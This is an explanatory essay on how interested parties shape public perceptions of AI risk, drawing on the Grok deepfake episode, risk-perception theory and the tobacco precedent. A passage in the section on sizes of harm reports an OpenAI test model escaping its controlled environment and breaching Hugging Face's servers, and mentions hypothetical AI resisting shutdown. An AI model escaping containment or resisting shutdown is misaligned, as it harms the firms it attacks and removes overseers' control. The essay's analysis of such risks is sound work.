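# Risk manufacturing: how governments, media and firms shape public perceptions of AI risk

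## What "risk manufacturing" means and how to test for it

Risk manufacturing occurs when parties with a stake in the outcome shape which dangers the public sees and how large those dangers seem. Companies, governments, news organisations, campaign groups and prominent experts may all do this, and they may play a danger down as well as up. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the idea usually appears as an accusation that AI companies talk about human extinction because doing so attracts investors or draws attention away from damage their products already do. The definition also covers the opposite accusation, that companies hide real dangers to keep selling.

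Accounts of a single danger can differ widely, as an episode from the winter of 2025–26 shows. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok and owns X, answered the press with an automatic message that read "legacy media lies", Dawn reported. Musk warned users that making illegal content would have consequences, and he also appeared to blame "adversarial hacking", according to AJ Bell's *UK welcomes new Grok restrictions after outcry over deepfakes*.

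In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, the British technology secretary, Kendall (2026), called the images "weapons of abuse" and held both the people who made them and the platform responsible. When X restricted image-making to paying subscribers, she called that "monetising abuse". In the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Samantha Smith, whose picture users had altered, told the BBC she felt "dehumanised". Another target of the images, writing in The Spectator Australia (*X's AI bot must stop stripping women*, 2026), rejected the idea of a "rogue machine" and blamed the men who had typed the requests.

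They were all discussing the same pictures, but they disagreed about who had caused the harm and what anyone should do about it. Each answer suited some parties better than others.

### Risk manufacturing and manufactured risk

The phrase "risk manufacturing" has no agreed founding text. Writers use it loosely, and many who argue that AI risk is manufactured don't use the phrase. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes AI doom as a story the industry has imposed. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that tales of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, goes furthest, accusing corporations of a "calculated campaign of fearmongering".

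All three concern exaggeration by companies, but companies are only part of the field. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts the AI debate into three camps: people who warn of an apocalypse and want technical research and global containment, "accelerationists" who treat regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage, and critical scholars who point to surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias today. Members of every camp gain something, if only influence or grants, when the public sees AI their way, so a test for risk manufacturing has to apply to all of them.

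Risk manufacturing means producing the public's picture of a hazard, whereas the similar sociological term "manufactured risk" refers to the hazard itself. Giddens (1999), in *Risk and Responsibility*, defined manufactured risk as risk that human development creates, above all through science and technology. He contrasted it with external risk, such as sickness or unemployment, which strikes individuals without warning but strikes a whole population regularly enough for insurers to draw up tables. Manufactured risks have little history, so nobody can calculate their odds with much confidence. Giddens was building on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who described a "risk society" preoccupied with managing dangers of its own making. Some writers on organisations also speak of the "manufacture of risk" when a firm's own workings create a hazard that leads to a disaster, such as the 1984 gas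 leak at Bhopal.

AI can be a case of both at once. Grok's image tool exposed millions of people to a new hazard, and the company, the government and the press then competed to describe it. The two ideas are also linked, because an interested party has more room to persuade when a risk has no insurance tables and listeners have little to check a claim against. Giddens observed that people dispute even whether the new risks exist.

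Giddens concluded from this that anyone who takes a new risk seriously must make a fuss about it, or nobody will act. The public will accuse that person of scaremongering if the danger turns out small, but will accuse officials of a cover-up if they stay calm and it turns out large. Even a warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. Giddens's example was AIDS. If governments frighten people into safer sex and the disease spreads less than forecast, people will ask why they were frightened. An unfulfilled prediction is therefore weak evidence that somebody manufactured the risk. Beck's chapter *World Risk Society* also anticipates readers' suspicion that all this worry is "hysteria" stirred up by the mass media.

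### Three sizes of harm

Much of the debate over AI is about which dangers deserve priority, but people use the terms for those dangers inconsistently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The differences between these terms matter for any claim that one kind of danger crowds out another.

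Everyday harms are injuries that AI already does to particular people, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. These harms, which include the Grok images, can be severe. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on the scale of a whole society. The usual example is a small group that uses an AI system to design and release a lethal pathogen. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. One example would be an AI system far more capable than people that pursues its own goals and resists every attempt to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential" for extinction alone, because most of the AI debate is about extinction, but they acknowledge that philosophers also count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia.

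Many cases fall in between. In July 2026 a test model at the AI company OpenAI got out of its controlled environment and breached the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach resembles an ordinary computer crime because it harmed one firm. But the same skill could do damage across a society if it were used against hospitals or a power grid, and people worried about existential risk describe just such an escape by an AI system, so a newspaper could file the story under any of the headings.

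Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, describe a similar progression in public services. First, AI causes a public body to discriminate between citizens. Later, people gradually lose control of water and electricity networks that have come to depend on AI. In the final stage, a runaway system poisons the water supply. They think bias is very likely and runaway AI unlikely, though far worse if it happened. The middle stage makes it hard to count media coverage or laws by type of risk, since a rule on AI in water systems protects against more than one kind of harm.

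### Danger is real, risk is a judgement

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Psychology of risk* that dangers are real but that there is no such thing as "objective risk". People invented the concept of risk to cope with danger and uncertainty, and every estimate of it depends on choices about what to count.

His clearest example comes from American coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, the mines became much safer. Measured by accidental deaths per employee, they became slightly more dangerous. Both statements are true, because

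deaths per employee = deaths per ton × tons per employee.

If deaths per ton of coal fall by half while each miner's output slightly more than doubles, each miner's chance of dying goes up. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has reason to cite deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to cite deaths per miner, and both can do so truthfully.

The Grok counts are a smaller example of the same thing. The Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, from a deliberately conservative count of images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million in the same episode, but it counted men, women and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. The group was hardly neutral, since Musk had sued it in 2023, but these differences in method could explain most of the gap without anybody having cheated.

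Slovic's position allows that some risk estimates are better than others. A miscounted death is still a mistake, and a model that rests on a false assumption will still mislead. But his position also implies that a party can shape the public's view of a danger using only accurate figures. Since every risk estimate involves choices, finding one proves very little. A charge of risk manufacturing needs a party with a stake and evidence that the choice made a difference.

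### Who gains, and whether it is true

Sætra and Danaher ask people in the AI debate to separate the evaluation of a risk from the politics of talking about it. They list five complaints that critics made in 2023 about public warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Critics said the warnings are speculative, divert attention from present harms, are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, keep people from enjoying AI's benefits, and feed hype. Only the complaint about speculation bears on whether the danger exists. The other four concern the motives of the people who warn or the effects of their warnings, and all four could be correct even if the danger is real.

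Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its source the genetic fallacy. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. If profiting from a belief were enough to make it false, AI would be neither dangerous nor safe, because some people gain when the public thinks it is dangerous and others gain when the public thinks it is safe.

Ahmadzai's essay overlooks this gap. He argues that the industry's alarm comes from its economic priorities and worldview, and that companies describe their models as wilful agents to escape blame for their own flawed protocols. He may be right about the blame. But the model in the Hugging Face case did get into another company's servers, and how dangerous that is depends on what such models can do, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain from describing it. Serazio (2026) avoids this mistake in *AI might "kill us all."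 That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He writes that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not", and that the risk and the money can both be real.

A speaker's interest still matters when listeners have little beyond the speaker's word to go on. Testimony is informative to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet had the claim been false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10 per cent. A disinterested expert would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. On hearing that expert's alarm, the listener should move to about 47 per cent, by Bayes' rule:

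(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47.

Suppose the warning comes instead from a company that would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real, because alarm is good for business. The same calculation then gives 10 per cent, which is where the listener began. Such a warning deserves no weight, but a listener who grows more confident that AI is safe because an AI company called it dangerous has made an error in the other direction.

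By the same reasoning, a statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left his post at Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to weigh the effect on the company. A speaker's interest also matters less when outsiders can inspect the evidence. Swoboda and colleagues' paper, which defends attention to existential risk against its critics, has a co-author who works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. That affiliation is a reason to read the paper closely, and a sceptic can do so without trusting its authors because they set out their premises one by one.

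### The five links

Showing that a company benefits from a fear establishes a motive and leaves most of the charge unproved. A full case of risk manufacturing has five links:

1. An interested party supplies a message about a danger.
2. News organisations or social media carry the message.
3. People come to believe it.
4. Policy follows.
5. Other harms lose attention.

Each link needs different evidence. Company statements and spending records can show who supplied a message, and counts of news stories can show who carried it. Surveys measure belief, but experiments are better at showing what caused it. Laws and budgets record policy. The link from media to belief is worth taking seriously for AI because, as *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes, coverage sways opinion most on new technologies that ordinary people have little personal experience with.

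Showing that one step in the chain caused the next is harder than showing that each step happened. Investment in AI and talk of extinction rose in the same years, and a critic might conclude that the talk brought in the money. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew the investment and the investment made people worry about where AI was heading. Two things that rise together may also share a cause. An investigator therefore has to ask, for each step, what would have happened without the one before it.

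The chain can also break between media coverage and policy. Musk blamed hackers and misbehaving users for the Grok episode, and the press carried his account. The British government still brought into force a new criminal offence for people who create such images and promised another for companies that supply the tools. The communications regulator also opened an investigation into X. An episode like this is an attempt at risk manufacturing, or a partial case. When a party plays down a danger, as here, the final link is different because the harm that would lose attention is the one being played down.

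None of the links requires a plan. When news of the Grok images broke, Reuters ran a headline beginning "Grok says" and Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, explains that a user had prompted the chatbot to produce text about the incident, and reporters treated the output as a company statement. xAI's only reply had been the automatic one. The coverage shifted responsibility from xAI to its software, which suited the company very well, but habit and haste among journalists are enough to explain it.

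Proving deliberate shaping requires more evidence, such as a memo, a payment or an instruction showing that a party foresaw the effect and acted to bring it about. Ahmadzai's word "calculated" implies this kind of intent, which motive alone cannot prove. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a disclosure rule might expose a paid campaign but would do nothing about a careless headline.

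### Three levels of the distraction claim

The last link has become a separate argument, the distraction claim, which holds that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to everyday harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the popular version as follows. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they advocate self-regulation, turns public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both the factual claims and the inference, since more investment in AI could pay for work on both present and future problems.

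That version combines three claims that can be true or false independently. The individual-level claim is that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about, say, a biased hiring system. Researchers can test this by showing warnings to some people and not to others. The media-level claim is that stories about catastrophe take space from stories about everyday harms, and researchers can look for evidence of this in counts of coverage over time. The institutional-level claim is that legislators, regulators and funders move effort from everyday harms to catastrophic ones, and researchers can look for evidence of this in statutes, budgets and research posts.

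A finding at one level is weak evidence about the others. People may be able to worry about two things at once while a funding agency with a fixed budget cannot pay for both. Conversely, a frightened public might press for broad laws that also cover biased hiring. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher quoted by Sætra and Danaher, argues that people must choose their worries because research money and attention are limited. Sætra and Danaher reply that regulatory attention may not be so scarce, and that the two sides might even join forces to pass rules covering both kinds of risk. The extent to which attention is fixed is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for individuals, newspapers and ministries.

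## Theories of why some dangers get more attention than others

People can't worry about every danger, so they notice only a few. Researchers have tried to explain which ones by studying individual psychology, group loyalties, news and gossip, rules of evidence, and the interests of firms and officials. They developed most of their theories between the 1970s and the 1990s to explain disputes over nuclear power, toxic waste and tobacco, so applying these theories to AI requires extrapolation.

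### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began asking people to rate the riskiness of technologies and activities on numerical scales. Participants also rated whether people chose to be exposed to each one, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and how well science understood it. Slovic found that most of these ratings rose and fell together in two clusters. One, "dread", covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect.

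The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more regulation they wanted. Expected deaths mattered much less to them than to experts. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. How much an accident frightens people also depends on what it seems to reveal about the future. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) points out that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little public disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control.

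A runaway AI system would score high on both dread and the unknown. Fraud committed with AI takes money from one victim at a time and resembles a familiar crime. Slovic's work therefore predicts that extinction will alarm people more than its estimated probability alone would suggest, and that fraud will alarm them less. The theory's prediction for biased hiring software is less clear. The software kills nobody, but the applicants it rejects cannot see it and never chose to be exposed to it.

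For many technologies, people who see a large benefit tend to see a small risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites this pattern as background to its comparison of expert and public views of AI. The experts saw less risk than the public did and gave it less weight in their overall judgement. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), perceived risks and benefits explained how favourably people judged AI, but the perceived likelihood of each development did not. If seeing more benefit causes people to see less risk, a company could make its product seem safer just by advertising how useful it is.

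The two clusters are less stable than textbooks suggest. *Public Health Crisis as a Stress Test* examined nine standard ratings in American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines. Catastrophic impact and fatal consequences consistently clustered with dread, but for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third cluster. The ratings also describe existing fears but do not show where they came from. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, identified familiarity, trust and privacy as influences on perceived risk, but found little systematic research on how those perceptions form.

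### Dangers that fit a way of life

Average ratings also conceal disagreement between groups. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky studied this disagreement in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that its members focus on those they can use to defend their way of life and to blame people who threaten it. For example, the Lele, a people of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other diseases, but they worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They attributed these misfortunes to particular kinds of immorality, often by a powerful elder.

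Douglas and Wildavsky distinguished three ways of life in modern societies. Hierarchists fear disorder and challenges to authority. Individualists value free exchange and see regulation as a danger in itself. Egalitarians distrust large organisations and watch for hidden or irreversible harm from them. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that hierarchists will worry about criminals and rogue systems, individualists about rules that stifle innovation, and egalitarians about surveillance and discrimination by big companies. Of the camps that *The Stories We Govern By* found in the AI debate, accelerationists fit the individualist type fairly well, and critical scholars fit the egalitarian type fairly well.

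The camp that warns of an apocalypse fits the theory less well. Its members often distrust AI companies, as egalitarians would, but put their hopes in technical experts and global controls, as hierarchists would. Egalitarians also have good reason to fear extinction, since it would be the most irreversible harm a large company could inflict. If the theory can explain, after the fact, both egalitarians who fear extinction and those who don't, it does not predict much. Critics also objected that Douglas and Wildavsky examined the motives of environmental campaigners much more closely than those of the industries the campaigners opposed. Under the theory, the dangers people select can still be real, as lightning is, and Douglas insisted that they were.

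### Who has to prove harm

Groups that want a danger officially recognised also have to satisfy rules of evidence. Ulrich Beck called these rules the "relations of definition", by analogy with Karl Marx's relations of production. They determine who decides whether a product is harmful, who must supply the proof and to whom, how much proof is enough, and who compensates the victims. Beck argued that industrial societies usually set these rules in favour of the producers of risk. Often no single party can be held responsible because each has followed the rules, a situation he called "organised irresponsibility".

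The burden of proof can decide a case on its own. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified female applicants. The gap of 10 percentage points could be discrimination or luck. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying gap is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.14,

or roughly from 4 points in women's favour to 24 points against them. If the rejected women have to prove discrimination to this standard, they lose, because the interval includes zero. But if the employer has to prove that the software puts women at a disadvantage of no more than 5 points, the employer loses on exactly the same figures.

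Beck's argument implies that many everyday harms from AI will go unrecognised, because the people who suffer them do not hold the software or data needed to prove them. A regulator that acts only on demonstrated damage will also never find enough of it before a catastrophe to justify preventing one. Beck's framework thus suggests that both kinds of danger could be neglected for lack of proof, to the benefit of firms.

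Beck offers questions to ask of any legal system more than a theory that predicts which dangers will get the most attention. Moving the burden of proof to producers also does not always weaken the strongest ones, because a large company can afford years of safety studies that a small competitor may be unable to fund.

### How a risk signal grows or fades

None of these theories traces how news of a danger travels. Kasperson and colleagues, a group that included Slovic, set out to combine psychology, culture and institutions in one framework, the social amplification of risk. They borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which "amplification" covers the weakening of a signal as well as its strengthening. The accident in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which they did not expect to kill anyone through radiation, illustrates each step:

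1. An event occurs. At Three Mile Island, a reactor failed and released some radioactivity.
2. The event gives off signals, which are pieces of information about the danger. One report warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days.
3. "Amplification stations" receive the signals and pass them on. These include scientists, risk managers, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station drops some signals, interprets others and attaches values to them before passing them on.
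4. The public responds. People use mental shortcuts, consult their own group, ask what the event portends, and may come to treat a place or a technology as tainted.
5. Secondary effects follow. Three Mile Island brought stricter rules, heavy losses for the plant's owner and stronger opposition to nuclear power.
6. People react to those effects in turn, and the consequences spread outwards to other companies, industries and places, like ripples in a pond.

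The last steps can change the physical danger as well as the perception of it. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation. The effects also reach parties who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter across all producers.

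Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of the information to matter in the third step: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries. Heavy coverage may raise alarm even when it is accurate and balanced, because reassurance rarely cancels out fear. Some experimental evidence suggests that people amplify risks when they pass information on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling made the risk sound greater.

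Researchers have begun to apply the framework to digital technology. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) treats a change to X's terms of service as the original signal, and users, online communities and X itself as the stations that amplified it. Complaints within a few communities grew into a crisis across the platform. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a similar build-up in online discussions of chatbots. Users listed consequences ranging from the death of traditional websites to disputes over "verifiable facts of history", and these separate worries became a story about the collapse of shared knowledge. Neither case shows that users' worries were excessive.

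The opposite process, attenuation, gets less attention in the AI debate. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues gave smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that caused little public concern. Attenuation can begin before the public hears about a hazard. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide amid public anxiety about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol also put significant amounts into the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air. If AI follows this pattern, a regulator under pressure over one danger may never assess another.

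Critics often object that "amplification" presupposes a true risk for society to distort. Kasperson and colleagues denied this. They shared Slovic's view that no risk is objective, and argued that public alarm may correct a technical estimate that left out lost trust or unfair exposure. But they also set out to explain why some risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" cause major concern, and *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) introduced the idea similarly. In practice, the expert estimate serves as the baseline. This works tolerably for radon, where there are death rates. But AI experts disagree so widely about extinction that anyone who calls public fear "amplified" has to choose which expert's estimate to compare it with.

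### Cascades of alarm and calm

People often adopt a belief about a danger because other people seem to hold it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) combined this observation with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, each person who voices a fear makes it easier to call to mind and more believable, which leads others to voice it too.

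Part of the process is informational, in that people treat what others believe as evidence. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames says that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes the claim because he trusts Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but takes it seriously after learning that Ames and Barr both believe it. By the time Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, and he assumes they can't all be wrong.

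No one in this chain need be irrational. Suppose that danger and no danger are equally likely beforehand, and that each person receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. People announce their conclusions in turn, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. The first two people raise the alarm, and then the third receives a signal that says "safe". For the third person, the odds of danger are

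(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 0.7 ÷ 0.3,

which is a probability of 70 per cent. The third person therefore joins the alarm. The fourth is in exactly the same position, because the third would have joined whatever the signal had been, so that announcement carries no information. A thousand people may end up agreeing on the strength of two signals.

If there is no danger, the first two signals are both false alarms 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They are both correct 49 per cent of the time, and the crowd then settles on calm. In the remaining 42 per cent they cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on a false alarm is therefore

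0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

This figure does not fall as the crowd grows. If 11 people instead wrote down their signals privately and voted, the majority would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and with 101 people it would almost never be wrong. The calculation is symmetrical, so the crowd also has a 16 per cent chance of ending up calm when the danger is real.

Such a consensus is fragile, because two people who published "safe" signals would bring the odds back to even, however many others had joined. Real crowds may change their minds less easily, because listeners often count followers as if each had checked independently. Kuran and Sunstein add that repetition alone can make a claim more believable, and that people join for the sake of their reputations as well as for information. For example, officials at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical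 dump, might endorse an alarming report they privately doubted because anyone who voiced doubts would have to explain them at length.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand how dangers gain public attention and use that knowledge. Such people work in business, government, the media and campaign groups. For example, corporations that want to limit lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, while environmental groups publicise Chernobyl. Their motives may be selfish or altruistic, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

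Few members of the public can check a claim about AI for themselves, so the theory of availability cascades predicts that opinion about AI could swing quickly in either direction. It also implies that a warning with a thousand signatures may rest on a handful of independent judgements, as may a widespread belief among engineers that the warning is silly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, called this "the most important idea and paper" he had come across in 20 years. He introduced it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he has an interest in a theory that explains public alarm as contagion, though the theory applies equally to optimism that spreads among investors.

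Cascades are hard to prove, because a survey taken afterwards would look the same whether people had copied one another or had all seen the same good evidence. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that timing helps distinguish the two, since people in a cascade change their minds one after another, while people responding independently to the same news would change theirs together. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) makes a more basic objection to Sunstein's approach. It argues that decisions about risk also endorse one vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. In their view, some of what Sunstein treats as error is disagreement over values, which more data will not settle.

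### Competition for limited attention

A fear can also fade because another replaces it. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) modelled social problems as competing for scarce public attention in "arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures and courts. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", because a front page has only so much space and a committee has only so many days for hearings. People working in each arena also follow the others, so a problem that succeeds in one tends to spread to the rest. It needs fresh drama to stay there, because audiences tire of repetition.

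Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's summary of the model, in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. A problem can gain attention without any change in the underlying danger. For example, scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public attention in the United States until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

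Applied to AI, the model predicts that extinction will get more attention than biased hiring because it is more dramatic, but that it will become stale without new AI systems, incidents or defectors to report. Whether everyday harms then get less attention depends on whether attention is measured by their share of AI stories or by the number of stories about them. Suppose a newspaper runs ten AI stories a month, nine of them about everyday harms, and later runs thirty, of which twenty-one are about everyday harms. Their share has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, but their number has more than doubled. The extra stories may have displaced coverage of other subjects, such as football.

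The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis applies the same idea to individuals. If people can handle only so many bad things at once, then when concern about one rises, concern about another should fall. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase in 2006, according to the Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. The claim that one danger distracts individuals from another rests on this hypothesis, although an experiment on AI that the University of Zurich described in 2025 found no such trade-off.

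Limits on attention do not explain why one event gets attention and a similar one does not. Of two famous environmental books, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which was about pesticides, got substantial coverage in the trade journal Chemical Week, while *The Limits to Growth* got little. Carrying capacity, the number of problems that can get attention at once, can also change. Blogs and social media let people make claims about social problems without needing space from an editor, although readers had no more time in the day.

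### The language of survival

Some speakers try to remove a problem from the competition for attention by presenting it as a matter of survival. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, leading figures in the Copenhagen School of international relations, called this "securitisation" in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They described it as a kind of speech in which a speaker, usually with some authority, declares that something valuable faces an existential threat and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. The speaker can then justify exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of normal rules.

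"Existential" has a broader meaning in securitisation theory than in the debate over AI risk, since the threat may be to a state, a currency or a culture as well as to the human species. Speakers who say that AI threatens humanity usually want to slow development down, perhaps by international agreement, while those who say that a rival's AI threatens the nation usually want to speed development up and keep it secret. Both groups talk about survival, which implies that complaints about biased hiring can wait. The theory therefore predicts that responsibility for AI policy will shift towards security agencies, and that dangers which fit a story about enemies will get the most attention.

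Wæver generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue and compromise. Lene Hansen pointed out in 2000 that because the theory covers only declarations, it leaves out people who cannot safely speak about a threat, such as some women facing violence at home. Other critics have said the theory is vague about who the audience is and how to tell when it has been persuaded, since legislators, voters and generals may respond differently to the same speech. The theory also doesn't help determine whether a threat is real, and real emergencies sometimes justify emergency measures.

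### Regulation that serves industry

Interest theories start from who gains. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and obtain it on terms that suit them, because a few firms share the gains while many people share the costs. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million customers one dollar a year and gives five companies two million dollars each. Each company will hire a lobbyist to gain two million dollars, but no customer will hire one to save a dollar. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. It can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on the industry for information, expertise and future jobs.

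*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by Yandle, explains how companies usually win such rules without asking for profits. The title refers to supporters of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied hard for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle had joined the government as an economist expecting to teach regulators to avoid waste, and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He concluded that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while the public sees only a noble purpose.

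In Yandle's account, regulators also have their own interests. They try to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement easy and not annoy legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. For AI, the theory predicts an alliance between people who sincerely fear catastrophe and large companies that would benefit from a licensing requirement. If the audits and lawyers needed for a licence cost five million dollars, a company with revenue of ten billion dollars would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of five million would spend all of it.

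A rule backed by such an alliance may still be a good one, and the Baptists may be sincere. Sunday closing may well have reduced drunkenness. The theory also does not predict which moral argument will succeed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) found that the winning "Baptist" arguments can vary dramatically from one American administration to another. Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Almost any rule benefits some company, so an investigator can find a bootlegger behind it afterwards. A stronger test would be to compare what a company lobbied for with the text that legislators passed, and check whether the company would have been better off with no rule.

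### The tobacco precedent

In the best-documented case of risk manufacturing, tobacco companies denied a danger. By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds had reviewed the research internally and reached a similar conclusion. That December the heads of the major American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, the companies said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research.

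The promise was central to the strategy. The companies set up a research committee that funded real scientists, many of whom worked on questions that had little to do with whether cigarettes kill. Spokesmen could then say that research was continuing and the matter remained open. The companies needed only enough uncertainty for smokers to keep smoking and legislators to wait, so they did not have to persuade anyone that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 internal document from the company Brown & Williamson stated the aim as "Doubt is our product". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) follows some of the same methods, and a few of the same scientists, into later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

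The tobacco case includes evidence of intent, which accusations against AI companies usually lack. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The case also shows the role of companies that sell a hazardous product, which the amplification framework doesn't treat separately. Kasperson and colleagues listed smoking as an attenuated risk in 1988, but their list of amplification stations has no separate entry for such companies. Some critics think AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy by advertising the dangers of their products instead of denying them.

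Doubt is a normal part of science, so the charge of manufacturing doubt is easy to misuse. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1950s that smoking and cancer might be linked because some genes caused both. He was a smoker and took consulting fees from the tobacco industry. His question was still legitimate, and other researchers answered it with better evidence.

### Where the theories make opposite predictions

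The finite pool of worry theory implies that a frightening story about a runaway AI system should leave people less concerned about biased hiring. The amplification framework suggests the opposite. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island might have increased public concern about the unrelated fields of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. By that reasoning, a scare about one kind of AI should make people more suspicious of all AI. Both effects could occur together if readers' fears spread from one danger to another while front-page space stays fixed.

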